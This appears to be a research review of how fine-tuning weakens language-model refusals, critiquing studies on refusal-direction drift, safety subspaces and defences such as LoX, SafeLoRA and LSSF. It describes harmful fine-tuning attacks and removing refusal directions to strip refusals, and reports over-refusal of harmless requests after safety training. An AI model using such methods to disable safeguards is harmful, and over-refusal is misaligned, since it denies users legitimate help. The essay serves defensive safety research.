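Aligned models often undergo more training after release. When a hospital or a bank fine-tunes one on its own documents, the model often becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the organization didn't intend that change. Fine-tuning also rotates the refusal direction, and some researchers conclude that this rotation is one cause of the weaker refusal. However, experiments from 2026 suggest that developers would often be misled if they checked a fine-tuned model by computing the cosine between its refusal direction and the original one.

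### Three tasks and two ways of rehearsing safety

The most direct evidence comes from *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. They trained with LoRA and merged each task's update into the weights before starting the next.

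To preserve the model's refusals, they mixed 500 safety examples into the data for each task: 350 harmful requests with written refusals, and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They tested two ways of training the model on these examples.

Training on refusals is ordinary SFT on the supplied answers, both the refusals and the helpful ones. Output matching, which the paper calls logit distillation, uses the original model as the teacher. At each token of a supplied answer, it compares the scores that the fine-tuned model gives to every possible next token with the scores that the original model gave, and penalises the squared differences. The full loss is

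$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four versions: plain fine-tuning, training on refusals, output matching, and both together. Output matching pulls the fine-tuned model back towards the original model's behaviour, while training on refusals can make it refuse more than the original did. This difference matters if the original model was not very safe. The original Mistral model, for example, complied with 52.1 per cent of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

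After each task, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed the refusal direction from the same 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, at one fixed layer and token position per model. They recorded its cosine similarity with the original direction and its length before normalisation. They also removed each model's current direction and measured on 60 other harmful requests what share of its refusals disappeared.

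### Similar rotations with opposite results

These are the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The over-refusal column gives the share of requests refused in OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Cosine with original | Length | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Refusals lost when direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
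| Mistral, original | 1 | 2.89 | 52.1% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 2.08 | 69.6% | 3.9% | −29% |
| Training on refusals | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 66.4% | 19% |
| Output matching | 0.976 | 2.92 | 46.7% | 18.1% | 32% |
| Both | 0.960 | 2.85 | 7.1% | 60.5% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 2.77 | 5.8% | 72.4% | 69% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.891 | 2.43 | 38.3% | 11.1% | 65% |
| Training on refusals | 0.827 | 2.51 | 1.2% | 77.2% | 6% |
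| Output matching | 0.995 | 2.79 | 4.9% | 74.9% | 71% |
| Both | 0.992 | 2.76 | 1.4% | 72.3% | 54% |

On Mistral, plain fine-tuning rotated the direction by about 43 degrees and training on refusals rotated it by about 44. The plainly fine-tuned model then answered more than two thirds of the harmful requests, while the model trained on refusals answered almost none. On Llama, the direction rotated further in the model that complied less, by 34 degrees compared with 27.

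Harmful compliance can also differ widely when the refusal direction barely moves. Output matching barely changed Mistral's refusal direction, with or without training on refusals, yet harmful compliance was 46.7 per cent in one case and 7.1 per cent in the other.

Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the change in direction, since the prompts were the same every time and the cosine stayed at 0.976 or above after three rounds of output matching. Accounting for the new direction's length does not make the cosine a reliable guide to refusal either. Multiplying that length by the cosine gives the distance between the harmful and harmless means along the original direction. From the averages in the table, that distance on Mistral fell from 2.89 to about 1.53 after plain fine-tuning and 1.75 after training on refusals. On Llama it fell from 2.77 to about 2.17 after plain fine-tuning and 2.08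 after training on refusals, so the model that refused nearly every harmful request had slightly less separation than the one that answered 38 per cent of them.

A cosine with the original direction also doesn't show which way the direction moved. Two directions that are each about 43 degrees from a third can be anywhere from nearly identical to 87 degrees apart. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compare the plain model's direction and the refusal-trained model's direction only with the original, not with each other, so their results don't show how far apart the two are.

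A model can comply with fewer harmful requests without getting better at telling them from harmless ones. Training on refusals made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard, five times the original share. Llama already refused 72.4 per cent of them, so the effect is clearer on XSTest, where its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.8 to 24.9 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent after output matching. Scores on the three tasks did not reflect these extra refusals. On Mistral, for example, the average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 for all four versions.

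Over-refusal depends partly on the mix of safety examples. In the two task orders tested with both kinds of safety training, raising the share of harmless examples from 30 to 50 per cent lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

### Refusals that survive removal of the direction

The most surprising result is that after Llama was trained on refusals, removing its own refusal direction eliminated only 6 per cent of its refusals, compared with 71 per cent after output matching. The direction still separated the harmful and harmless prompts used to compute it, but it no longer had much effect on whether the model refused.

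One reason may be that the mechanism moved. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that another direction or layer could now carry refusal. Refusal could also have spread over several dimensions. The harmful prompts came from OR-Bench and the harmless ones from XSTest, so part of the difference between their mean activations may reflect how the two benchmarks are written. This choice of prompts makes it easy for a direction to keep separating the two sets of prompts after losing its causal role.

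A simpler possibility is that refusal became so strong that removing one direction was no longer enough to stop it. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal exceeds 1, and removing the direction subtracts 1.5. A signal of 2 falls to 0.5 and the refusal stops, but a signal of 4 falls to 2.5 and the model still refuses. The jump in over-refusal on XSTest fits this account. Repeating the measurement at every layer and position would help distinguish the explanations, since a mechanism that had moved should appear at a different layer or position.

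The gap is smaller for Mistral, where removing the direction eliminated 19 per cent of refusals after training on refusals and 32 per cent after output matching. The −29 per cent for plain fine-tuning means that refusals increased when the direction was removed. However, this model refused only about nine of the 60 requests before the removal, so two or three more refusals are enough to produce that figure.

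### Other seeds, other orders and Gemma

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds. The behavioural results barely moved:

| After three seeds, mean ± standard deviation | Plain | Training on refusals | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmful compliance | 75.3 ± 1.3% | 1.1 ± 1.0% | 45.4 ± 1.8% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 41.0 ± 2.5% | 1.5 ± 0.6% | 4.2 ± 2.2% |
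| Mistral, refusals lost | −26 ± 36% | 20 ± 3% | 28 ± 3% |
| Llama, refusals lost | 65 ± 8% | 6 ± 1% | 69 ± 2% |

The contrast on Llama is therefore not due to chance in a single run. But the published seed tables omit cosines, so we can't use them to estimate how much the rotation itself varies by chance.

Task order had a much larger effect than the seed. Across all six orders, plain fine-tuning left harmful compliance between 57.9 and 76.2 per cent on Mistral and between 19.6 and 52.1 per cent on Llama. It was highest when the science questions came last. On Llama, harmful compliance right after the science questions was 10.4 per cent when they came first, but averaged 47.7 per cent when they came last. The damage from a dataset depends on the model's earlier fine-tuning, so a safety test after one round is a poor predictor of safety after the next.

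A check on Gemma-2-9B, with one task order and one seed, gives partial support. Removing the refusal direction eliminated 15 per cent of refusals after training on refusals and 59 per cent after output matching, similar to the results on Llama. The model gave harmful answers to three of 240 requests (1.2 per cent) after training on refusals and five (2.1 per cent) after output matching. Gemma was too safe at the start for this small difference to show whether one method made it safer than the other.

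### The case for holding the direction still

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, view the direction more favourably. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, and recomputed the refusal direction at every layer during training. Its cosine similarity with the original direction fell in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The fall tended to be larger in deeper layers of the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2. Du and colleagues plot the cosines but don't tabulate them, so we can't compare the drift precisely with the figures for Mistral and Llama above.

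They then tried to stop the drift with a method called ProCon. For every token of a training answer, ProCon records how far the original model's activation lies along the original refusal direction, and penalises any change:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l,\,j} \left|\, r^{(l)\top} x_j^{(l)} - r^{(l)\top} x_{j,0}^{(l)} \right|.$$

Here $l$ runs over the layers and $j$ over the answer's tokens, $x_j$ is the current activation, and $x_{j,0}$ is the original model's. A strong penalty throughout training hindered learning of the new task. Applying the strong penalty only in the early epochs, when drift was fastest, worked better. The table gives the average success rate across six kinds of attack.

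| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty early, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one percentage point of plain fine-tuning in all the penalised versions. The penalty also raised the cosine similarity with the original direction, especially in the deeper layers. Safety examples without any penalty brought Llama-2's figure down to 35.3 per cent, so the penalty has an effect beyond that of the extra data.

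This is better evidence than a correlation between drift and harm, because Du and colleagues held the model's position along the direction fixed and safety improved. But the direction can still rotate while that position stays fixed. Suppose the difference between the harmful and harmless means changes from (4, 0) to (4, 3). The component along the original direction is still 4, so a penalty on that component would be zero, yet the direction has rotated by 37 degrees. The penalty also acts at every layer and on every answer token, so some of the benefit could come from restricting the model's activations in general. Applying the same penalty along random directions with matched variance would test this, but the paper doesn't report that control.

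The safety of the starting models also matters. All three models resisted most attacks before fine-tuning, so anything that kept them close to their original state would keep them fairly safe. The original Mistral model in the sequential study was not safe, and output matching kept its refusal direction stable but also preserved most of its harmful compliance. The two studies are compatible if a stable direction is a sign that fine-tuning has left the original refusal mechanism alone, in which case the model's safety depends on how well that mechanism worked to begin with.

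In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and tracked a refusal subspace instead of a single direction. They measured drift as 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles between the old and new subspaces. Drift and attack success rose together, while harmful prompts produced less and less activation in the original subspace. Their defence penalises changes inside that subspace and brings attack success close to the original model's. The tracking result alone is weak evidence that drift causes attacks to succeed, since almost anything that grows during training will rise with attack success.

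*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that write code. Harmful fine-tuning rotated a direction for harmfulness by 54.4 degrees on average, and a defence called SafeHold cut this to 20.4 degrees. Before fine-tuning, the probability of opening with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across five models. After fine-tuning, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.07 without the defence and from 0.34 to 0.77 with it.

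In all this work, the unprotected training pushed the model towards compliance, so less movement of the refusal direction almost necessarily meant more safety. This pattern does not hold for training on refusals, which pushes the model towards refusing. If a developer does not know whether new data will make the model more or less compliant, a low cosine is a reason to run behavioural tests and cannot replace them. A high cosine may be more reassuring. In the sequential study, no version with a cosine above 0.95 was less safe on average than the original model on HarmBench. But all those versions included output matching on safety examples, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a model can lose its safety while keeping its direction.

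### Adversarial training

Drift is no better at explaining how a model becomes robust. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SFT on ordinary chat data with R2D2, a defence that trains a model to refuse attack prompts while continually updating those prompts against the model. Both runs started from the Mistral-7B base model, so they are examples of alignment training rather than fine-tuning of a finished assistant. For each run, Lan and colleagues measured how far a three-dimensional subspace rotated between the first checkpoint that refused consistently and step 500.

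| Measure | R2D2 | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Largest principal angle at step 500 | 42.6° | 53.3° |
| Attack success at the reference | 0% | 64.0% |
| Attack success at step 500 | 25.0% | 57.8% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused at the reference | 100% | 28.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused at step 500 | 22.8% | 7.6% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that the amount of drift does not explain robustness. The final checkpoints alone are weak evidence against ProCon, because the SFT model had drifted more than the R2D2 model and was also easier to attack. The changes within each run are stronger evidence. Attack success fell slightly during SFT, even though the direction rotated more than it did during R2D2, where attack success rose from 0 to 25 per cent.

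The comparison between R2D2 and SFT is still rough because each training method had only one run, and the two sets of angles use different references and candidate directions, so they are not on a common scale. The attack success rates also come from a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers generated new attacks against the final R2D2 model, one attack method succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. They did not generate new attacks against the SFT model, so it is not clear that R2D2 ended up more robust. R2D2's early success is also less impressive because at step 50 the model refused every safe XSTest prompt and gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary requests.

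### When the direction changes place

Lan and colleagues also searched for the best direction at each checkpoint instead of fixing the layer in advance. They accepted only directions whose removal had little effect on responses to safe prompts. Under R2D2, the best direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100 but in layer 0 at steps 250 and 500, a change they would have missed by measuring only layer 24.

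It is less clear that refusal itself moved to layer 0. Late-layer directions could still separate harmful from safe prompts but became less usable under the selection rule's limit on side effects, so the rule explains part of the move. The new candidate also scored much lower than the old one. Removing a refusal direction normally makes a model refuse less, but when the researchers removed the new candidate at step 500, the model refused more. Attack success fell from 25.0 to 0.3 per cent, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 22.8 to 36.4 per cent.

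Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* that ordinary fine-tuning can also change the best layer and token position for the refusal direction. They tried to repair a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on medical data by strengthening a refusal direction in its weights. Using the original model's direction cut the success rate of one strong attack from 31 to 4 per cent, while using the fine-tuned model's own direction at the same layer cut it only to 25 per cent.

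The old direction was evidently still usable in the new model. Chhabra and colleagues found that the layer's output along each direction was about a quarter smaller than before fine-tuning. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the layer's own weights; the layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers. This kind of damage can reduce refusal without rotating the direction much, so it would not show up in cosine similarity.

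In their comparison, though, the original direction came from the last token of the prompt, while the fine-tuned model's came from four tokens earlier. At the last token, where the model starts its answer, the repair was much more selective for harmful requests along the original direction. The original direction's advantage may therefore come from the token position as much as from using the original model.

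## Is there a safety subspace in the weights?

A refusal direction can move to another layer, or lose its effect while still separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The weight update from alignment training avoids some of these problems because it can be measured without prompts. Several defences assume that a few leading directions of this update account for a model's safety. Two research groups tested that assumption using nearly the same construction, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

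### Extrapolating the alignment update

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, make the case for a safety subspace. They take the singular value decomposition of the alignment update $\Delta_A$ in each weight matrix, put the first $k$ left singular vectors in the columns of $U_k$, and call the space that these vectors span the safety subspace. Their hypothesis is that later fine-tuning, with update $\Delta_{ft}$, harms safety by counteracting $\Delta_A$ along these directions. They measure how much of the total update lies in the subspace before and after fine-tuning:

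$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\|U_k U_k^{\top}\Delta_A\|_F}{\|\Delta_A\|_F}, \qquad R_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\|U_k U_k^{\top}(\Delta_A + \Delta_{ft})\|_F}{\|\Delta_A + \Delta_{ft}\|_F}.$$

Each is the square root of an energy share. They varied the starting model's robustness by aligning Llama-2-7B with DPO on four different amounts of data from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Before the mathematics training, attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time.

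| Alignment examples | Attack success after GSM8K | $R_{\text{align}}$, $k=10$ | $R_{\text{ft}}$, $k=10$ | Ratio, $k=10$ | Ratio, $k=2000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 53% | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 32,800 | 32% | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 45,000 | 36% | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 65,600 | 15% | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The ratio fell below 1 every time, and it fell furthest in the model that lost the most safety. But the attack figures are noisy. For the model trained on 22,500 examples, the paper gives 53 per cent in this table, 47 per cent in another and 33 per cent in the text.

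The ratios are also weak evidence of counteraction, because adding any unrelated update would lower them. Suppose $\Delta_{ft}$ has nothing to do with $\Delta_A$ and is $s$ times as large. On average, a share $k/d$ of its energy falls in the subspace, so

$$R_{\text{ft}}^2 \approx \frac{R_{\text{align}}^2 + s^2 k/d}{1+s^2}.$$

With $d = 4096$, the value at $k = 10$ fits if $s$ is 2.4 for the model with the fewest examples and 1.5 for the one with the most. The same two numbers then come close to the other published values:

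| $k$ | 22,500 examples: measured | Unrelated update | 65,600 examples: measured | Unrelated update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.295 | 0.284 | 0.369 | 0.362 |
| 500 | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.531 | 0.532 |
| 2000 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.757 | 0.789 |

The calculation is rough, since the measured values are averages over matrices of different shapes, but it shows that dilution could explain the ratios without any counteraction. Dilution could also explain why the ratios track safety. A model aligned on fewer examples took fewer training steps, so its alignment update was probably smaller and the same mathematics training diluted it more. If fine-tuning instead undoes alignment inside the subspace, the inner product between $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_{ft}$ there should be clearly negative. Perin and colleagues don't report its sign.

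Their behavioural evidence is better. They added back only the first few directions of each matrix's update to the base model and looked for the smallest number that restored the aligned model's refusals on the 100 requests. Six were enough for the model with 65,600 examples and three for the others, in matrices with thousands of directions. The defence, low-rank extrapolation or LoX, then exaggerates that part of the update before anyone fine-tunes the model:

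$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_0 + \Delta_A + \alpha\, U_k U_k^{\top}\Delta_A.$$

With $\alpha = 1.25$, the leading part of the update becomes 2.25 times its original size. For the model with 65,600 examples, attack success after fine-tuning was:

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
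| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Identity Shifting (a published attack) | 84.3% | 42.3% |

Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 37.1 to 36.5 per cent. LoX did less well in other cases. In the model with 22,500 examples, it raised the success rate of the Identity Shifting attack from 69.3 to 81.3 per cent, and in a Mistral model with 65,600 examples it lowered attack success after fine-tuning on Alpaca only from 69 to 66 per cent. The 42.3 per cent in the table averages three runs that gave 12, 38 and 77 per cent. Even before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered helpfulness scores from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5.

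The leading directions seem to matter more than the rest. When Perin and colleagues extrapolated six directions with $\alpha = 1$, the Identity Shifting attack succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7.3 per cent for 100 directions and 84.7 per cent for the whole update. They did not test random directions with the same total change in weights, so part of the benefit could come from moving the model further from its base in any direction.

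### Testing whether the subspace is specific to safety

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the leading directions affect safety more than they affect other learning. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. They used the alignment updates of the released chat models and their own narrower safety updates, which came from training base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety.

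The directions the paper keeps are right singular vectors in its text but left singular vectors in its formulas, as in LoX. The formulas are coherent, because the projection multiplies the update from the left, but such a projection cannot distinguish updates by their inputs. Let $u$ be an output direction, $h$ an input typical of harmful requests, and $g$ an input typical of mathematics, at right angles to $h$. The updates $uh^{\top}$ and $ug^{\top}$ overlap completely on the output side and not at all on the input side. A safety mechanism that differed from other learning only in its inputs would therefore look entirely shared in these experiments.

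In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each model once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update inside the leading directions of $\Delta_A$ and measured accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared the results with their two controls, random directions from $\Delta_A$ and directions from a random matrix. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, mathematics training raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.61. Keeping the leading half of the directions gave 0.55, and both controls gave 0.53. The table converts such results into shares of the full effect of fine-tuning, with half the directions kept:

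| Model | Accuracy gain: leading | Controls | Harmfulness gain: leading | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43%, 43% | 69% | 43%, 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27%, 27% | 49% | 22%, 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 0%, 14% | 44% | 28%, 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43%, 39% | 56% | 45%, 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50%, 50% | 52% | 21%, 25% |

The leading directions beat both controls every time, for useful and harmful learning alike, but held no more of either update's energy than the controls did. The energy share rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it would by chance. This fits the dilution account of LoX's ratios, since fine-tuning doesn't appear to concentrate in the alignment subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions are those where a change in weights has a large effect on behaviour, whatever its purpose.

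They also say that the two kinds of learning benefit equally, but their results do not quite support this. Averaged over the five models, the leading directions kept 47 per cent of the accuracy gain, against 33 to 35 per cent for the controls, and 54 per cent of the harmfulness gain, against 30 to 32 per cent. The advantage is larger for harmfulness, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on, because some accuracy gains are as small as 0.07 and no runs were repeated. There may also be a copying error in the tables, because six of the harmfulness scores for Llama 2's controls are identical in this experiment and the next one, although the updates came from different data.

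The second experiment reversed the projection. The researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then removed the leading directions from the resulting update. If harm were concentrated in those directions, harmfulness should have fallen faster than accuracy. They report that accuracy fell faster than it did when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. However, the tables for this experiment have a caption about keeping directions, and their scores rise with the number of directions, whereas removal should lower them. Whichever operation the tables show, the published figures for Llama 2 7B at one half of the directions show no selective effect. Harmfulness was 2.15 for the leading directions and 2.09 and 2.15 for the controls, with accuracies of 0.25, 0.26 and 0.25 respectively. Working on one layer at a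 time in Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not separate harmfulness from accuracy either.

In their third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between whole updates. A harmful update and an alignment update push safety in opposite directions, so a safety subspace, if one exists, should appear in both. All the pairs overlapped more than chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the harmful and alignment updates were not the top pair in any layer of any model. With the narrower safety updates, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. The results were similar on a Llama 3.2 1B model that they aligned with DPO.

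This result is not decisive, because the updates were produced differently. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update started from the base model and followed the developer's own recipe. The shared starting point alone could raise the overlap between the useful and harmful updates. The narrower safety updates avoid the difference in recipe but did little for safety. Llama 2 7B scored 4.27 for harmfulness as a base model, 3.54 after safety tuning and 1.74 in its released chat version. An update that leaves a model this harmful may contain little of the mechanism the researchers were looking for. The overlap between two safety updates from separate runs would be a useful reference. An overlap of 0.3 between safety and mathematics would be low if two safety runs overlapped at 0.9, but not if they overlapped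 at 0.3.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers ran 5,000 prompts each from a mathematics dataset and two harmful datasets through the models and compared the subspaces in which activations at the last generated token varied most. The subspaces for the two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with the one for mathematics. But a subspace of high variance can easily leave out a refusal direction. In the aligned OLMo 3 model, for example, activations vary unusually little along that direction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the difference-in-means vectors that other researchers remove or add.

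### Important, exclusive or reproducible

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate three properties that "safety subspace" can imply. A subspace is important if changing the weights inside it changes how safely the model behaves. It is exclusive if those changes don't affect other abilities and changes outside it don't affect safety. It is reproducible if a second alignment run, with a different seed or different data, would produce the same subspace.

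A direction can be important for safety without being exclusive to it. For example, a layer's output may serve both refusal and mathematics, so that damage to it harms both. A direction can also recur across fine-tuning runs without being important for safety or exclusive to it. The gradient for a weight matrix is built from the matrix's inputs, so if every chat prompt shares a large common component, every fine-tuning run will tend to change the weights along that component, even if it has no bearing on safety.

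| Experiment | Important? | Exclusive? | Reproducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoX: keep three to six directions | Yes, for refusal of 100 requests | Not tested | Not tested |
| LoX: extrapolate | Probably, but no random control | Helpfulness fell somewhat | Not tested |
| Ponkshe and colleagues: keep leading directions | Yes | No: mathematics gained too | Not tested |
| Ponkshe and colleagues: remove leading directions | Yes, but no more than the controls | No selective effect on harm | Not tested |
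| Ponkshe and colleagues: overlap of updates | Not tested | Evidence against, with unequal starting points | Needs repeated runs |
| Ponkshe and colleagues: overlap of activations | Not tested | Weak evidence against | Not tested |

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that some directions strongly affect refusal in a given model, but they dispute that these form one subspace that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning. For LoX to work as a defence, the directions only need to be important to safety. The two papers do conflict over LoX's claim that fine-tuning counteracts the subspace, and there the energy results favour Ponkshe and colleagues.

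*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) argues that LoRA builds a nearly separate subspace for safety and so preserves general ability. It compares the top eight directions of a safety update with the top eight of the model's own weights and records the largest cosine between any two. This was typically below 0.1 after LoRA training and generally above 0.4 after full fine-tuning. For two random sets of eight directions at a width of 4,096, the largest of the 64 cosines would usually be around 0.04, so the LoRA result is not far from chance. But a LoRA update trained on mathematics might also avoid the model's main directions. If it does, the separation is a property of LoRA and not specific to safety.

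### Defences that project or add back

*Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced a defence that assumes more than LoX does. For each layer, it computes $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, normally from a public chat model and its base model. It projects a LoRA update onto the resulting subspace if the original and projected updates are not similar enough (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). The method needs no data or further training.

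Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give the matrix that does the projecting as

$$P = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\|V\|_F}.$$

This operation multiplies the update's component along the $i$-th left singular vector of $V$ by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$, whereas an ordinary projection would leave anything inside the subspace at its original length. If $V$ has singular values 10, 1 and 1, the factors are 9.9, 0.099 and 0.099. If all three singular values are ten times smaller, so are the factors. SafeLoRA can therefore reduce harm partly by shrinking the fine-tuning update, which would also weaken whatever the user wanted the model to learn.

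A subspace also contains the negative of every update in it, so the alignment subspace contains $-V$, the update that would undo alignment completely. If $V$ has singular values of 10, 1 and 1, the cosine between $-V$ and its projection is 0.99, which is high enough that SafeLoRA would leave the update unchanged. The method can work only if the updates that damage safety in practice mostly lie outside the subspace.

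Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to the Mistral and Llama models they had fine-tuned on three-task sequences without a defence, using the same projection matrices throughout. They projected the updates only after all training had finished, so training on each later task started from an unprotected model. They also did not measure task performance after projection. Their comparison therefore helps show whether the subspace can be used to repair a finished model, but not whether projection protects a model during training or preserves its new skills.

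*SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safe one, built SafeLoRA's subspace for Qwen-2 in two ways, once with the base model and once with a version tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projected updates were identical, but an off-the-shelf instruct model was not sufficient. This is limited evidence that the subspace is reproducible across reference models, but not that it is reproducible across separate alignment runs.

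Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, make the boldest claim, that the safety subspace is isolated from general ability and stays put during fine-tuning. Their method (the name stands for low-rank safety subspace fusion) begins with a safety vector $\delta$, the weight difference between a safe model and a deliberately compromised copy. They then run 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the safe model and take the leading left singular vectors of each layer's activations. The projection onto these vectors filters the safety vector, and the result goes back into a fine-tuned model $W_{ft}$:

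$$W' = W_{ft} + \alpha\, U_r U_r^{\top}\delta.$$

Zhou and colleagues choose the number of directions $r$ for each matrix by the entropy of the squared singular values, so they keep fewer directions when the matrix's activations concentrate in a few.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify questions from Yahoo Answers, with some harmful examples in the data, and its refusal rate on AdvBench fell to 4 per cent. LSSF raised the rate to 100 per cent, while accuracy went from 0.63 to 0.64. RESTA, an earlier method that adds back a safety vector without LSSF's filter, raised it to only 33 per cent and cut accuracy to 0.25. In another test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on jailbreak examples to make it safer, and its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the filtered part of that change to the original model gave the same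 AdvBench refusal rate as the full change, 98 per cent, and a BBH score of 68.5.

These results show that a filtered safety vector can restore refusals with little loss on other tasks, which is more selectivity than Ponkshe and colleagues found. But Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates that taught mathematics or harm, while Zhou and colleagues projected a vector chosen for its effect on safety. A random projection of the same rank would also shrink that vector and might spare general ability for that reason alone, but LSSF does not include this control. The subspace is also not always small. In one layer of Llama 3.1, the share of directions kept differed by more than 30 percentage points between two matrices, so at least one of them kept over 30 per cent.

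The claim of stability is based on the success of the repairs. Zhou and colleagues do not recompute the subspace after fine-tuning and compare it with the original by principal angles. Their proof that the safety vector and the model share a subspace also assumes its conclusion. They argue that changes which suppress general ability cannot be principal components of the activations because such changes do not affect safety. But principal components are the directions of greatest variance, whether or not they affect safety.

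### Sensitive directions defined by curvature

The size of an update along some direction shows how far training moved the weights, not how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from that dependence instead. They measure safety as the average log-probability that a model gives to desirable answers, and assume that alignment training has already made the model optimal on them. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in all the weights together, the loss of safety is then

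$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sharply the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. Its leading eigenvectors span the sensitive subspace. A defence might try to stop fine-tuning from changing the weights within this subspace. In a network with billions of weights, fine-tuning on an unrelated task should change them very little there even without a defence.

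Springer and colleagues argue that this initial separation doesn't last. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, continuous gradient descent moves the weights by

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3).$$

Even if $g$ is orthogonal to the sensitive subspace, $Hg$ may not be. If it isn't, the weights drift into the subspace in proportion to $t^2$. Safety loss grows with the square of that drift, so it grows as $t^4$.

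An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows this. Suppose safety depends only on $y$, with loss $4y^2$, and the fine-tuning loss is $-x + xy$. Gradient descent from the origin moves only $x$ at first. As $x$ grows, the fine-tuning loss develops a slope in $y$, and $y$ drifts to about $-t^2/2$ after training time $t$. The safety loss is then about $t^4$, or 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.0016 at $t = 0.2$.

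Springer and colleagues' theorem covers training with no projection, so it does not establish their claim that a fixed subspace cannot protect a model during training. They argue that a projection fails unless one keeps updating it, and they single out defences such as *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which constrain fine-tuning to preserve behaviour on harmful prompts. But if the defence in the example removes the $y$ part of every step, $y$ stays at zero and the safety loss never rises. The theorem shows only that a defence cannot rely on the first gradient being harmless.

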